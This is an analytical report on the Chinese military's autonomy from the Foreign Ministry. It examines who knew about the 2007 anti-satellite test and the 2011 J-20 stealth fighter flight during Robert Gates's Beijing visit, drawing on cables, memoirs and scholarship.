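# The People's Liberation Army's autonomy from the Foreign Ministry in Chinese arms-control and security talks

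## Who commands China's military, and who speaks for China abroad?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It takes its orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body chaired by the party's general secretary, not from the government ministries that conduct China's diplomacy. Foreign governments seeking an explanation for a Chinese missile launch or warship movement usually ask China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (the Foreign Ministry). That ministry has no authority over the PLA, and its diplomats may have had no warning of the event.

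In January 2007, the PLA destroyed a Chinese weather satellite with a missile, and Beijing said nothing for almost two weeks. Foreign officials have worried since then about whether Chinese diplomats know what the military is doing and whether a diplomat's promise binds it. The worry now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, US officials reported an understanding about human involvement in the military use of AI.

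### The party's army

Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes the PLA as a party army because it serves the Communist Party rather than the People's Republic, unlike the US Army, a national army that serves the United States. The party's constitution, as revised in October 2022, commits the party to "absolute leadership" over the PLA (Communist Party of China 2023, English text). The Central Committee, which has roughly 200 full members, decides who sits on the Central Military Commission (CMC), and party organisations inside the PLA follow the Central Committee's instructions.

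The *NIDS China Security Report 2012*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, described party committees in every unit of regimental size or larger, party branches in companies, and political commissars who hold the same rank as the commanders they serve beside. The commissars' job is to convey the party's will to the troops.

State law also places the armed forces under the party's leadership, in Article 21 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as revised by the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The law gives the CMC unified command and the authority to decide strategy and weapons, appoint officers and organise exchanges with foreign militaries. The State Council, the cabinet that oversees China's ministries, handles defence industry, mobilisation and veterans and shares in managing the budget, but it commands no troops. On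 paper the party and the state each have a CMC, but the same people normally sit on both.

Article 16 adds that the CMC works under a "chairman responsibility system". The phrase dates from the 1982 state constitution and came back into use in 2014, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Updated National Defense Law*. Under Xi, it has meant that he has the right to make every military decision himself. He has also been shrinking the commission. He cut it to seven members in 2017, and by October 2026 only he and one general, Zhang Shengmin, remained, according to the Associated Press report *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (ABC News, 2026).

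The Ministry of National Defence (the Defence Ministry), which outsiders often mistake for a Chinese Pentagon, mainly manages the armed forces' relations with foreign militaries, the press, civilian ministries, and the local governments that help with recruiting. The minister is a serving officer of the highest rank, but he is outside the chain of command for combat operations, as the political scientist Shanshan Mei and the former US Army attaché Dennis Blasko explained in Defense One's *Did China just demote its defense ministry?* (2024). Ministers used to have a seat on the CMC, which gave them direct access to the top leader, but Admiral Dong Jun, minister since December 2023, has not had one.

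In his meetings abroad, Dong works from terms the leaders have already set. When he met the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, on 19 November 2026, the two agreed to "deliver on the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to China Military Online's *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart* (2026). China has no exact equivalent of the American secretary of defence. Michael Swaine, in *China's Assertive Behavior Part Three*, a study from the last years of Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, found that the general secretary filled both that role and the commander-in-chief's, while the CMC's two uniformed vice-chairmen did most of the work.

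The Foreign Ministry is one of the State Council's ministries, and the CMC ranks above all of them. In 2024, however, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, personally outranked the defence minister, Dong, because Wang sat on the Politburo, the party's leading body of about two dozen people, and Dong did not. Wang's rank gave him a voice in high policy but no power to question or stop an admiral.

### Where the two lines meet

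Xi signed the order issuing the Regulations on International Military Cooperation as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), not as president. The regulations came into force on 1 March 2021. Although they deal with a subject close to diplomacy, *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* (Sbragia and Allen 2022) describes the management system they set up as internal to the armed forces. The CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation, which ranks thirteenth in protocol order among the commission's fifteen departments, handles the day-to-day work. The Defence Ministry has an office of the same name. The two appear to be a single office with two names, so a foreign officer who thinks he is dealing with a government ministry is probably dealing with the CMC.

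A diplomatic inquiry starts with China's diplomats. After the 2007 anti-satellite test, foreign governments called them in, but many had nothing to tell them. An embassy can pass the question to the Foreign Ministry in Beijing, but the ministry cannot order the PLA to reply. To get an answer it can rely on, the ministry has to refer the question to someone with authority over both it and the PLA, who can send it down through the Central Military Commission (CMC) to the officers who know. James Mulvenon, in *Rogue Warriors?*, called the result in 2007 a "disturbing period of bureaucratic silence".

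Very few people have that double authority. The Politburo's Standing Committee, a small group of top leaders, takes the final decisions on foreign and defence policy, but when Swaine wrote it had included no PLA officer since 1997. In practice the general secretary linked it to the military. The defence minister also sat on the party's foreign affairs commission in 2022, as its only member in uniform, according to Sbragia and Allen. Article 17 of the defence law provides for a mechanism to coordinate "major national defense issues". Below that level officials "may" hold meetings "as appropriate", but the article does not require commanders to warn diplomats before a test.

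In Washington, National Security Council staff would normally clear with civilian officials, beforehand, any military action likely to upset another country. Swaine found no Chinese regulation requiring anything similar. Even the PLA's own foreign affairs office might not be told, because the departments that ran operations, exercises and weapons tests outranked it and did not routinely consult it. For this last point he relied on one well-placed Chinese officer, and Xi has since reorganised those departments, so it describes the Hu years better than the present.

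### Four meanings of autonomy

Many scholars assume a tacit bargain between party and army, called "conditional compliance", in which the PLA stays politically loyal and the party leaves it a good deal of freedom in military affairs. Phillip Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, thinks Xi's removal of so many senior generals may have ended the bargain. But people who speak of the PLA's "autonomy" can mean at least four different things.

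People who call the PLA autonomous may mean that its officers act without the top leader's approval. Evidence of this would include a leader countermanding the act, an inquiry, officers losing their posts over it, or documents proving that nobody had asked for approval. The National Institute for Defense Studies thought it "nearly inconceivable" that the PLA would act against the party's will, because the party is so thoroughly built into it. That argument has some merit, but it concerns loyalty, and a loyal commander can still exceed his instructions. Saunders points out that the commissars and discipline inspectors wear uniforms themselves, so the party has largely relied on the PLA to police itself.

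Another possibility is that the leader approves a military action and nobody tells the diplomats. Evidence of this would include both a Foreign Ministry without answers and signs that the leader or the Central Military Commission had known all along. Evidence of only one of these is more common than evidence of both. The Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test* (ASAT is short for anti-satellite) reports that American scholars who held interviews in Beijing were fairly sure the navy had not told the Foreign Ministry of its plan to take a nuclear submarine through Japanese waters in November 2004. Even if they were right, that does not show whether Hu Jintao knew about the voyage.

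Control of information and contacts can also give the PLA autonomy. Saunders notes that secrecy has long been one of the PLA's main sources of bureaucratic power. Signs of this kind of autonomy are civilians having to ask the military for basic facts and getting them late or not at all, and officers deciding which foreigners get a meeting. An army can do this and still be obedient. During the SARS epidemic, the PLA at first tried to hide cases in its own hospitals, then gave way to civilian instructions. In *From party-army to civil-military in China*, Samantha Lomeli interprets this as proof of subordination.

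Officers can also influence policy without disobeying anyone, by winning an argument in a meeting. Before an American and South Korean naval exercise in July 2010, General Ma Xiaotian said that China "strongly opposed" it, while the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson voiced only "serious concerns". The ministry later adopted Ma's wording. The National Institute for Defense Studies noted that, to outsiders, the military appeared to have set the line. It may have done so, but the party leadership could equally have hardened its position and instructed both the PLA and the ministry. A convincing case for military influence would need some evidence of the internal debate. Swaine doubted that the PLA had significant continuing influence over the fundamentals of foreign policy, but saw more influence over specific lower-level actions.

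### Three explanations for a surprise

When the PLA does something and China's diplomats seem not to know about it, there are three competing explanations.

Unauthorised action means that the PLA acted without the approval of China's top leader. The Jamestown Foundation's article on the 2007 test raised this possibility, but it also suggested that the programme might have been too secret for anyone to inform the Foreign Ministry. This second explanation is compartmentalisation, in which the leader approved the activity, at least in general, but the diplomats were not told. Deliberate signalling means that the leadership planned both the military act and the diplomats' silence or surprise. Lomeli cites the scholar Andrew Scobell, who saw the 2007 test as a calculated effort at deterrence aimed at an American audience.

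Each explanation leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | Who knew beforehand | How fast an explanation came | Punishment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | PLA commanders, but neither the leader nor the diplomats | Slowly and with contradictions, since the leader must first find out what happened | Likely, though perhaps quiet or delayed |
| Compartmentalisation | The leader, at least in outline, and the CMC, but not the Foreign Ministry | Slowly from the diplomats, then consistently once the leadership has settled the wording | None for the act itself |
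| Deliberate signalling | The leader and the planners; diplomats either know and keep quiet or are ignorant by design | When the leadership chooses, with the wording ready | None, and possibly promotion |

Speed is a poor test because a delay fits all three. Punishment is a better test in principle, but Chinese officers fall for many reasons, and the public charge may be merely formulaic. When Xi brought down two top generals in January 2026, the military's newspaper accused them of "seriously trampling on and harming" the chairman responsibility system. In *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, Holly Snape examined party and military documents to work out what that accusation meant, but acknowledged that they could not settle why the men had fallen.

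The hardest cases are those in which a leader has approved a programme but not a date. Swaine judged that the general secretary probably heard about major weapons and exercise programmes but almost certainly did not hear about individual tests in advance. If so, a test could genuinely surprise a leader who had approved the programme months before. His surprise would be a result of compartmentalisation and would not prove that the army had acted without his authority.

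Compartmentalisation is also hard to distinguish from signalling because diplomats may know nothing in either case. Telling them apart requires evidence of purpose, such as an identifiable audience, a date that suited the message, and officials who followed it up. The National Institute for Defense Studies offered the rule of thumb that close coordination between the PLA and the ministries means the party has attached a clear political aim to an operation. This rule is less useful when the plan is for diplomats to look surprised.

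The answer affects how far negotiators can trust China's promises. If commanders act without approval, even the leader's promises are unreliable. If the problem is compartmentalisation, his promises should hold, but those made by diplomats who do not know what they are promising are doubtful. If China is signalling deliberately, the system is working, and a promise is only as reliable as the leadership means it to be. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) warned after the satellite test that a military without effective civilian supervision could start a crisis or make one worse.

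### What outsiders have to go on

The formal structure is much easier to describe than what people do inside it. Nobody outside the system has seen the orders. Mulvenon offered his explanations of the 2007 test as possibilities because there was so little data on how Beijing had handled it. Swaine wrote that outsiders knew "almost nothing" about how often the top civilians and generals talked privately about foreign policy, or what came of those talks.

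Foreign officials who met Chinese leaders can give firsthand accounts of what a leader said and how he looked when he said it. They cannot know whether any surprise he showed was real, or what his aides had told him before the meeting.

Interviews in China give a closer view of how the system works, but they can be unreliable. Many of Swaine's informants were repeating rumours or second-hand accounts, shaped partly by their own interests, and he considered much of the Hong Kong and Taiwan press notoriously unreliable. Some of the most cited claims about coordination between the PLA and the Foreign Ministry come from such interviews.

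Official statements are useful because they have a date and a speaker, but they are controlled. Article 16 of the party's constitution bars a department's party organisation from voicing views on major national policy outside the party without authorisation, so a spokesperson who claims to know nothing may be ignorant or may be following instructions. The PLA also publishes selectively. Sbragia and Allen could not explain why it announced some routine talks with foreign militaries and not others. Mei and Blasko noted in Defense One that, by August 2024, it had gone more than five years without a defence white paper.

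The remaining evidence is timing. Foreign governments can often establish when a missile was launched or a ship changed course, and anyone can look up when Beijing first commented on it. The delay is probably the best-established fact in most of these cases, but it is still ambiguous, because the Foreign Ministry could be silent while it waits to learn the facts or while it waits for permission to release them.

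## Did the Foreign Ministry know about the 2007 anti-satellite test?

Beijing took twelve days to publicly confirm the January 2007 test. Many foreign officials and scholars saw the delay as evidence that the Foreign Ministry had not known about the test, and some concluded that Hu Jintao had not known either. The evidence that the ministry had no warning is fairly good, but the evidence about Hu is limited and conflicting.

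### What the PLA destroyed

The PLA carried out the test near the Xichang space centre in Sichuan at 5:28 pm Washington time on 11 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test*. A ballistic missile carried up a small, non-explosive interceptor, which destroyed the old weather satellite Fengyun-1C by hitting it about 530 miles above the Earth. It was already the morning of 12 January in China, as Quam points out in *China's Military Space Programs*, so the silence that followed was a day shorter by the Chinese calendar.

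The collision left 3,536 pieces of debris larger than 10 centimetres, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The debris made the test a diplomatic matter because it threatened the satellites of countries that had no dispute with China. In a secret cable of January 2008, later leaked, the U.S. State Department (2008) told its embassy in Beijing that the United States had already moved satellites to avoid the debris, and that most of the trackable fragments would stay in orbit until the late 2030s.

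The cable also noted that Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which China has joined, requires a country to consult others before doing anything in space that it has reason to believe would interfere harmfully with their peaceful activities. China's civil space agency had also helped develop international guidelines that call on countries not to destroy satellites deliberately if long-lived debris might result. If the Foreign Ministry did not know about the launch in advance, it could not have offered consultations about it.

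China's diplomats also had to defend their country's stated policy against weapons in space. In June 2006 China's disarmament ambassador had warned the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, of the "unimaginable consequences" of deploying such weapons, according to the Jamestown Foundation. After the test the Foreign Ministry insisted that the policy had not changed. This claim had some basis, because the draft treaty that Russia circulated in 2007, which American officials believed China had helped to write, would not have banned the development of a ground-based interceptor like the one the PLA had just used, according to the U.S. State Department's *Request to Allies for New Demarche to China* (2008).

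### From interception to confirmation

American intelligence agencies had anticipated the test. In early January one of them warned that China might be about to attempt an interception, and officials decided not to ask Beijing to stop because they expected it to refuse. The China Economic Review's *US had advance knowledge of anti-missile test* reports this, summarising a *New York Times* report.

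The first approach recorded in the State Department's cables came on Monday 15 January, four days after the interception, when Ambassador Clark Randt delivered a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, to He Yafei, an assistant foreign minister. A senior State Department official, Robert Joseph, also protested to the Chinese ambassador in Washington. Washington asked Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea to do the same, and the French and German ambassadors in Beijing went to the Foreign Ministry on their own initiative. They asked how the test fitted China's stated policy on space and received "no sensible answer".

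The test became public on 17 January. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control analyst, had noticed satellite-watchers discussing unusual debris and wrote about it on his blog, and the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported the test later that day, according to IDA's *Chinese Defense, Security and Space Policy*. The White House confirmed it on 18 January. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, said the same day China's diplomats, including the ambassador in Canberra, had told him they were not aware of the incident and would get back to him.

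On 19 January the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Liu Jianchao, told Reuters that he did not know of a test and had seen only the foreign reports. The Defence Ministry's foreign affairs office told another news agency that it was not aware of a test either. A general at the PLA's Academy of Military Science told a party-owned newspaper that destroying a satellite was "just ordinary technology", but did not confirm that China had done it. Mulvenon collected all three statements.

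By then American officials were using the protests partly to find out who in Beijing had known about the test. Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, told the *New York Times* he wondered how high up in the Chinese government people had known of it and approved it. He expected the protests to force a discussion among China's top leaders.

China gave its formal reply in private on Sunday 21 January. He Yafei told Christopher Hill, the US assistant secretary of state who was in Beijing for talks on North Korea, that the test threatened nobody and that China had no plans for further tests "for the time being". The Washington Times (2007) reported that Hill had discussed the test that night with Vice Foreign Minister Wu Dawei. Hill may have spoken to both men, but the cables are better evidence of who delivered the reply. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber wrote in *Foreign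 Affairs* later in 2007 that Li Zhaoxing, the foreign minister, was still saying about ten days after the test that he had no confirmed information.

On 22 January, a State Department spokesman said that China had acknowledged the test to Hill, according to AFP's *China Admits Anti-Satellite Test, Says Not A Threat To Anyone* (2007). Liu publicly confirmed the test the next day. He said that China had nothing to conceal and had briefed the countries concerned soon after they asked, according to SpaceNews. When asked about further tests, he said only that nobody had informed him of any.

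The Foreign Ministry publicly confirmed the test twelve days after it happened, but for the first four days it may have had no question to answer. It replied privately to Washington's démarche after six days, two days before the public confirmation. Six days is slow for a government that already has the facts, but not especially slow for a ministry that has to get them through the Central Military Commission.

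Liu's claim to have seen only foreign reports should also be treated with caution, because an assistant minister in his own ministry had received the American protest four days earlier. Liu may not have been told, or he may have meant that he had no Chinese confirmation. Either way, the ministry knew by 15 January what the United States was alleging, so its later claims of ignorance are poor evidence of what it had known on 11 January. Another reason for caution is that the Defence Ministry gave the same denial, even though it represented the armed force that had carried out the test.

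### The rival explanations

More than a month after the test, Mulvenon set out three possibilities, which he called speculations. In the first, Hu and the other civilian leaders knew nothing about the programme or the test. In the second, Hu knew about the programme in general but not the date of the test. In the third, Hu or other senior leaders knew about the test but failed to foresee the reaction, either because they had not prepared for success or because they thought Washington would keep quiet.

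Mulvenon thought the second explanation most plausible. Yet by his own reasoning the silence fits the first best, since leaders who had just discovered a secret weapons programme would need time to question the officers involved. It fits the third worst, because leaders who knew the date could have prepared a statement. His preference therefore rests less on the length of the silence than on a sensible view of how large militaries work, in which national leaders, including American presidents, do not follow every weapons test.

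Gill and Kleiber were more certain about Hu, writing that he undoubtedly knew of the programme and supported it. They thought the PLA had probably gone ahead without consulting the Foreign Ministry or other civilian bodies, though they did not consider it a rogue organisation. Hu was the only civilian on the CMC, so if he did not tell the diplomats, hardly anyone else could have. Their evidence about the ministry came largely from foreign officials, who had heard Chinese diplomats try to explain the test and concluded that nobody had told the diplomats about it.

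A roundtable at the US National Defense University in February 2007 produced a more detailed version of the same idea. Saunders and Lutes (2007), in *China's ASAT Test*, reported that participants thought Hu had almost certainly approved the overall programme, and some thought he might have approved each test. One participant suggested that two closed groups had been involved. The first, perhaps at the level of the CMC, approved anti-satellite programmes. The second, made up of the laboratories and the General Armaments Department (the PLA body then in charge of weapons development), built and tested the weapons. If few people belonged to both groups, those who understood the politics might not have known the technical details, and the engineers might not have thought about the politics.

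This finding was not wholly independent, since Mulvenon took part in the roundtable and Saunders and Lutes cited his article. Much of the American analysis from early 2007 drew on the same few facts, chiefly the twelve days and the diplomats' poor performance.

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, and Jeffrey Lewis offered new evidence from conversations with Chinese people who knew the programme from the inside. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (2007) summarises the talk they gave that November. Their informants traced serious work on the weapon to the early 1980s and said that it had lacked money until 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and China's defence spending rose. Lewis argued that China tested the weapon when it did because the technology was ready. His *Yes, Virginia,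 ASATs Are Threatening* (2007) adds that the Chinese participants all described a process "driven by technology", not by military requirements or a negotiating strategy, and that the strength of the foreign reaction had surprised China's leaders.

Engineers and officials have reasons to describe a weapon test as a technical matter, since that account makes them look careless at worst. Kulacki and Lewis said they did not know whether China had aimed the test at the United States. But their informants also described the test as a mistake and a policy failure, which people repeating an official line would be unlikely to do.

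Eric Hagt of the World Security Institute in Washington thought the test was a deliberate message. In *New Frontier in Sino-U.S. Relations*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Hagt (2007) called it implausible that China had run the test without carefully considering the consequences, given how much it had at stake in space. He described the test as mainly a strategic response to American plans to dominate space, and perhaps a desperate attempt to stop Washington from putting weapons there. He granted that, with so little information coming out of Beijing, miscommunication or clumsy miscalculation was hard to rule out.

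### The programme, the date and the answer

The rival accounts are easier to compare if one asks separately who approved the programme, who chose the test date, and who should have prepared an answer for foreign governments.

Hu's approval of the programme is the least controversial point. The PLA had been testing the system for at least eighteen months, using money and launch facilities that would have been hard to hide from Hu as chairman of the CMC. The Chinese scholars whom American diplomats consulted in late January thought the same. One of them says in U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Chinese Scholars Comment on Anti-Satellite Test* (2007) that there was "absolutely no way" it could have gone ahead without Hu's knowledge and approval, and that the Foreign Ministry had not been lying when it appeared ignorant. However, none of these scholars had known of the test beforehand, and they were reasoning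 from how the system normally works.

China's defence white papers from 1998 to 2004 opposed putting weapons in space, but the December 2006 edition, published weeks before the test, omitted this position. The omission might show that civilians knew where the programme was heading. Mulvenon thought it amounted to a warning, and some participants at the National Defense University saw it as a sign of coordination across the bureaucracy. The official who coordinated the white paper told American scholars that it left the subject out because China had already covered it in a separate arms-control paper in 2005. Even if the omission was deliberate, a diplomat could have known that the wording was changing without knowing that a launch was weeks away.

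There is much less evidence about the date. *Assessing the Meaning of the Chinese ASAT Test* (Swaine 2007) suggests that, outside the units that ran the tests, perhaps only Hu had known about them, and that even he might not have heard about each one. In *Hu's in Charge* (Minnick 2007), an article in the trade paper *Defense News*, a former US defence attaché in Beijing went further, citing the Foreign Ministry's slow response to the démarche as evidence that Hu or other top policymakers had not known. The inference is weak, because the ministry would have been just as slow to respond if they had known but not told it.

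Lin Chong-Pin, a former deputy defence minister of Taiwan, speculated to Minnick that the commander had already failed twice and did not dare assure Hu that the next attempt would work. Lin thought this was why nobody coordinated with the Foreign Ministry beforehand. He had no direct evidence, but his theory explains how an obedient officer could leave both Hu and the diplomats unprepared.

If Hu had known nothing at all, he would probably have punished somebody. Mulvenon named General Chen Bingde, the head of the General Armaments Department, as a likely candidate, but Chen became chief of the general staff in September 2007. His promotion counts against unauthorised action, though not conclusively, because Mulvenon also thought a leader might avoid punishing anyone for fear of a nationalist backlash or damage to his own prestige.

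The best-documented failure in 2007 is that China had no public response ready. When it exploded its first nuclear device in 1964, it had a statement ready the same day that proposed a world summit on banning nuclear weapons. In 2007 its diplomats had no statement, and two ministries denied knowledge of the test. The lack of a statement and the denials are the main difficulty for Hagt's reading, and a greater one for the theory that China wanted to force the United States into treaty talks. China could send a deterrent message without a statement, since it could expect American sensors to detect the collision, but it would gain little by having its own spokesmen deny that anything happened. The roundtable participants mostly dismissed the treaty theory.

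Mulvenon's third possibility fits the missing answer better than he allowed, because leaders who expected no serious protest would have had no reason to draft a reply. Kulacki and Lewis thought officials had probably heard that the debris would raise the risk of damage to another satellite by about 1%, a figure that would not alarm an engineer. One of the scholars in the embassy cable similarly thought the PLA might have described the test to the leadership in highly technical terms that played down its international implications. A diplomat who was present might have pointed out that foreign governments would look at the number of fragments rather than the added risk.

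The Foreign Ministry therefore most likely did not know about the test on 11 January, learned of it from the Americans by 15 January, and had confirmation and an agreed line from its own side by 21 January at the latest. Hu very probably knew about the programme. It is unclear whether he knew the date, and the timeline cannot settle this because his diplomats would have been just as unprepared either way.

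### The tests nobody protested about

The January launch was not the PLA's first attempt. American officials told the *New York Times* that two earlier tests, on 7 July 2005 and 6 February 2006, had both failed. Other officials told *The Washington Times* (2007) that the interception was the first success in four attempts. The number of failures depends partly on what the tests were meant to do. The Secure World Foundation says outsiders do not know whether the PLA meant the test before January's to hit anything or only to pass close by.

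The United States detected these launches but, according to Swaine, "silently monitored each shot" and complained only after China had destroyed the satellite. The participants at the National Defense University thought this silence might have led Beijing to underestimate the consequences of a successful test. One of them argued that earlier complaints could have overcome the compartmentalization and forced China's leaders to consider the programme as a whole.

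Protests normally go to foreign ministries, so if Washington had protested in 2005 or 2006, China's diplomats would have learned that the PLA was shooting at, or near, a satellite. They would then have had a reason to ask questions and perhaps time to draft an answer. Washington's silence may have protected its intelligence sources, but it also helped keep the ministry uninformed.

This only partly explains Beijing's surprise. A missile that misses does not add thousands of fragments to a busy orbit, and the intelligence agencies that detect it can keep the news to themselves. After a successful test, astronomers around the world were bound to notice the debris. Mulvenon therefore thought it a "staggering case of mirror-imaging" for Chinese leaders to expect Washington to hide the test as they might have done themselves. But leaders do make bad assumptions, and China's may still have made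 this one.

### How the PLA answered American officers

General Peter Pace, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was able to question the PLA in person when he visited China in March 2007. He met the defence minister, the chief of the general staff and Guo Boxiong, a vice-chairman of the CMC. Afterwards he said that China's intent was still unclear, according to Mulvenon's *Make Talk Not War*.

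Admiral Timothy Keating, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, pressed harder when he met Guo on 11 May. He said the test was a confusing signal from a country that claimed to want a peaceful rise. Guo chuckled and said he could not understand why the world had reacted so dramatically to a "normal scientific experiment". He denied that it had threatened any country or left much debris, then tried to move the conversation to Taiwan. Keating kept to the subject for a few more minutes, and afterwards called Guo's explanation "a partially complete answer".

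Guo was one of the two or three most senior officers in China, so ignorance is a poor explanation for his vague answer, which was close to the one the Foreign Ministry had given in January. By May the vagueness was almost certainly policy. The PLA's own leaders were saying much the same thing as the diplomats, so the diplomats' vagueness was no longer evidence that the PLA had kept them uninformed.

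Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, raised the test with his counterpart, Cao Gangchuan, in Beijing on 5 November. When asked whether he had received a further explanation, Gates said that he had raised American concerns and "there was no further discussion", according to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, *US Defense Secretary Gates and PRC Defense Minister Gao, Joint Press Appearance* (2007). The U.S. State Department judged that the PLA's senior officers had been only slightly more forthcoming about the test than the diplomats.

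In January 2008 Washington prepared a second démarche to the Foreign Ministry, asking how China had estimated the debris beforehand, whether it would test such weapons again and what notice it would give if it did. The only assurance about further tests had been He Yafei's statement to Hill that China had no plans for any for the time being, and Chinese officials had since stopped repeating it.

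## Did Hu Jintao know about the J-20 flight during Robert Gates's visit?

On 11 January 2011, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, asked Hu Jintao in Beijing about the J-20, a new Chinese stealth fighter that had made its first reported flight a few hours earlier. The Americans thought Hu looked surprised, and some of them suspected that the PLA had flown the aircraft without telling him, even though he chaired its Central Military Commission (CMC). They could see Hu's reaction for themselves, whereas after the 2007 anti-satellite test foreigners had to guess what he had known from how his diplomats behaved.

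### An awkward day for a first flight

Gates had come to repair military ties, which China had cut a year earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. His trip had already fallen through twice, according to Muscara (2011) of the news agency Inter Press Service. Hu also had reason to want a quiet week, because his state visit to the United States ran from 18 to 21 January (Pacific Forum, 2011). Hu had invited Gates and ordered the PLA to smooth over its relations with the Pentagon, according to a *New York Times* report carried on the website of the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

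Gates's main proposal was a dialogue on nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyber operations that would include senior civilians and officers from both countries. On Monday 10 January the defence minister, Liang Guanglie, said only that China would study it.

The J-20 took off the next day from an airfield in Chengdu, more than 900 miles from Beijing, and flew for about 15 minutes. Photographs appeared on unofficial military websites a few hours before Gates reached the Great Hall of the People that afternoon.

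By the American account, Hu and his civilian advisers were startled and had no answer ready when Gates raised the flight. Hu confirmed the test, apparently later in the same meeting, and told Gates that it was pre-planned and unrelated to his visit. When reporters asked whether he believed this, Gates said that he did and that he took Hu "at his word", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pure Coincidence*.

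### What Gates saw and what he concluded

A senior US defence official who would not be named said that Hu had looked surprised, according to Pessin (2011) in *Chinese Leaders Surprised by Fighter Test During Gates Visit*, a Voice of America report. Gates himself did not mention this to reporters that day. The official said it was clear that "none of the civilians in the room had been informed". Someone at the table could see that Hu looked startled, but could only infer that nobody had informed him. The official also did not say whether any officers in the room had known.

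Gates made the claim in his own name the next morning, but more cautiously, saying that the civilian leadership "seemed surprised by the test" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Media Availability with Secretary Gates at the Great Wall of China*, 2011). When a reporter suggested that he had signalled concern about a rift between the PLA and the civilian leadership, Gates replied that he had talked less about a rift than about this surprise.

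On 14 January Gates went further at Keio University in Tokyo. A transcript posted by the journalist Kosuke Takahashi (2011) shows that he made his best-known remark, that there were signs of a "disconnect" between China's military and civilian leaders, in answer to a law student rather than in his speech. He now said there had been "pretty clear indications" that the civilians were unaware of the flight. He grouped the flight with the 2007 test and a 2009 confrontation with an American surveillance ship, but for those two he relied on what "we think" and "our information", not on anything he had witnessed.

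Gates also said that bureaucratic mistakes might be part of the problem, since American forces had more than once held an exercise without noticing that a foreign visitor was in Washington. He called the lack of communication "a worry" but said he had no doubt that Hu was in command, the point the Los Angeles Times chose for its headline, *Gates confident of China leader’s control over military* (2011).

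Gates was much less charitable in his memoir, published three years later. According to Kulacki's *Robert Gates on China* (2014), he called the episode a "politically portentous stunt" that the PLA had aimed at him. In Tokyo he had said that China's leaders "may not have known" about the anti-satellite test, but in the memoir he concluded that they hadn't known. He also complained that the PLA "hadn't received the memo" about a nuclear dialogue that Hu and President Bush had agreed to start in 2006. Kulacki thought the memoir gave readers too little information to judge whether these suspicions were justified.

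Gates therefore came to draw stronger conclusions from the same observations in the Great Hall. His memoir does not necessarily contradict his earlier trust in Hu's word, because Hu may have honestly repeated an explanation his officers gave him.

The Americans also had reasons to publicize the story. In *Gates*, a report for the Pentagon's own news service, Jim Garamone wrote that the unnamed official said the omission showed why Gates's proposed dialogue was necessary. Pessin thought the decision to tell reporters about Hu's surprise showed that the delegation was angry about the timing. Neither motive makes the account false, but the account comes entirely from the American side. Chinese officials issued only a brief summary of the meeting and did not address the American impression that Hu had not known.

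### Reasons to doubt Hu's surprise

Hu chaired the Central Military Commission, and the J-20 was no longer a secret. The Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011) reported that the first photographs began circulating on Chinese websites around Christmas. The aircraft had made at least four high-speed ground runs since early November, according to The Washington Times (2011). In the week before the flight, one group of officials arrived to watch on the Thursday in a Boeing 737, and two more planeloads came on the Friday. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, later told Congress that the flight "was not a surprise", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clapper*.

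The private intelligence firm Stratfor found it extremely difficult to believe that Hu had not known about the flight. It argued that if the PLA had acted alone and embarrassed him, China was far less stable than even Stratfor's own analysts had suspected.

This evidence, most of which concerns the J-20 programme, makes it very hard to believe that Hu was unaware of the aircraft or that nobody had told him it would fly soon. But he could have known both without knowing that it would fly on Tuesday, just as American intelligence could expect a flight without knowing the day.

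The photographs of the flight itself are stronger evidence against the view that Hu did not know. They had been online for hours when Gates arrived, so Hu's staff could have learned of the flight without the PLA's help. Rodger Baker of Stratfor thought it would be startling if Hu had gone into the meeting so poorly briefed. If he did, both his officers and his civilian aides had failed to inform him, and military secrecy is only part of the explanation. Hu may instead have known about the flight and been surprised only that Gates brought it up.

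Radio Free Asia's *China's Fighter Jet Triggers Power Play* cites a Hong Kong newspaper report that Xi Jinping, then Hu's heir apparent, had watched the aircraft taxiing in Chengdu early that month, and adds that some analysts believed he had coordinated the flight. Xi had recently become the only other civilian on the CMC, so if the report was right, Hu was not the only civilian who could have foreseen the clash. But this is a single newspaper report, and it does not show what Xi told Hu.

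### A date set in Chengdu

Swaine suggested a more ordinary explanation in The New York Times' *Test Unrelated to Gates Visit, China Says* (2011). He said local factories ran China's aircraft development, and engineers had more say than political or military officials over when to fly. He thought it at least possible that senior leaders had not known the precise day, and said some would call it quite possible. Abraham Denmark of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said Hu was far too busy to track every weapons test.

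Swaine later described how such information might fail to reach the top. The CMC chairman reportedly had a secretary or assistant who kept him informed about the PLA, but outsiders could not establish whether this person, or anyone else, was responsible for warning him about activities that might upset another country. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping had known the top commanders personally and had the authority to demand that the PLA consult them. Hu's generation of leaders had less personal influence over the military and knew less about it.

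A first flight is also hard to schedule far in advance, because it depends on the weather and on how the ground tests go. In one run the previous Thursday, the J-20 almost left the ground before its parachutes slowed it.

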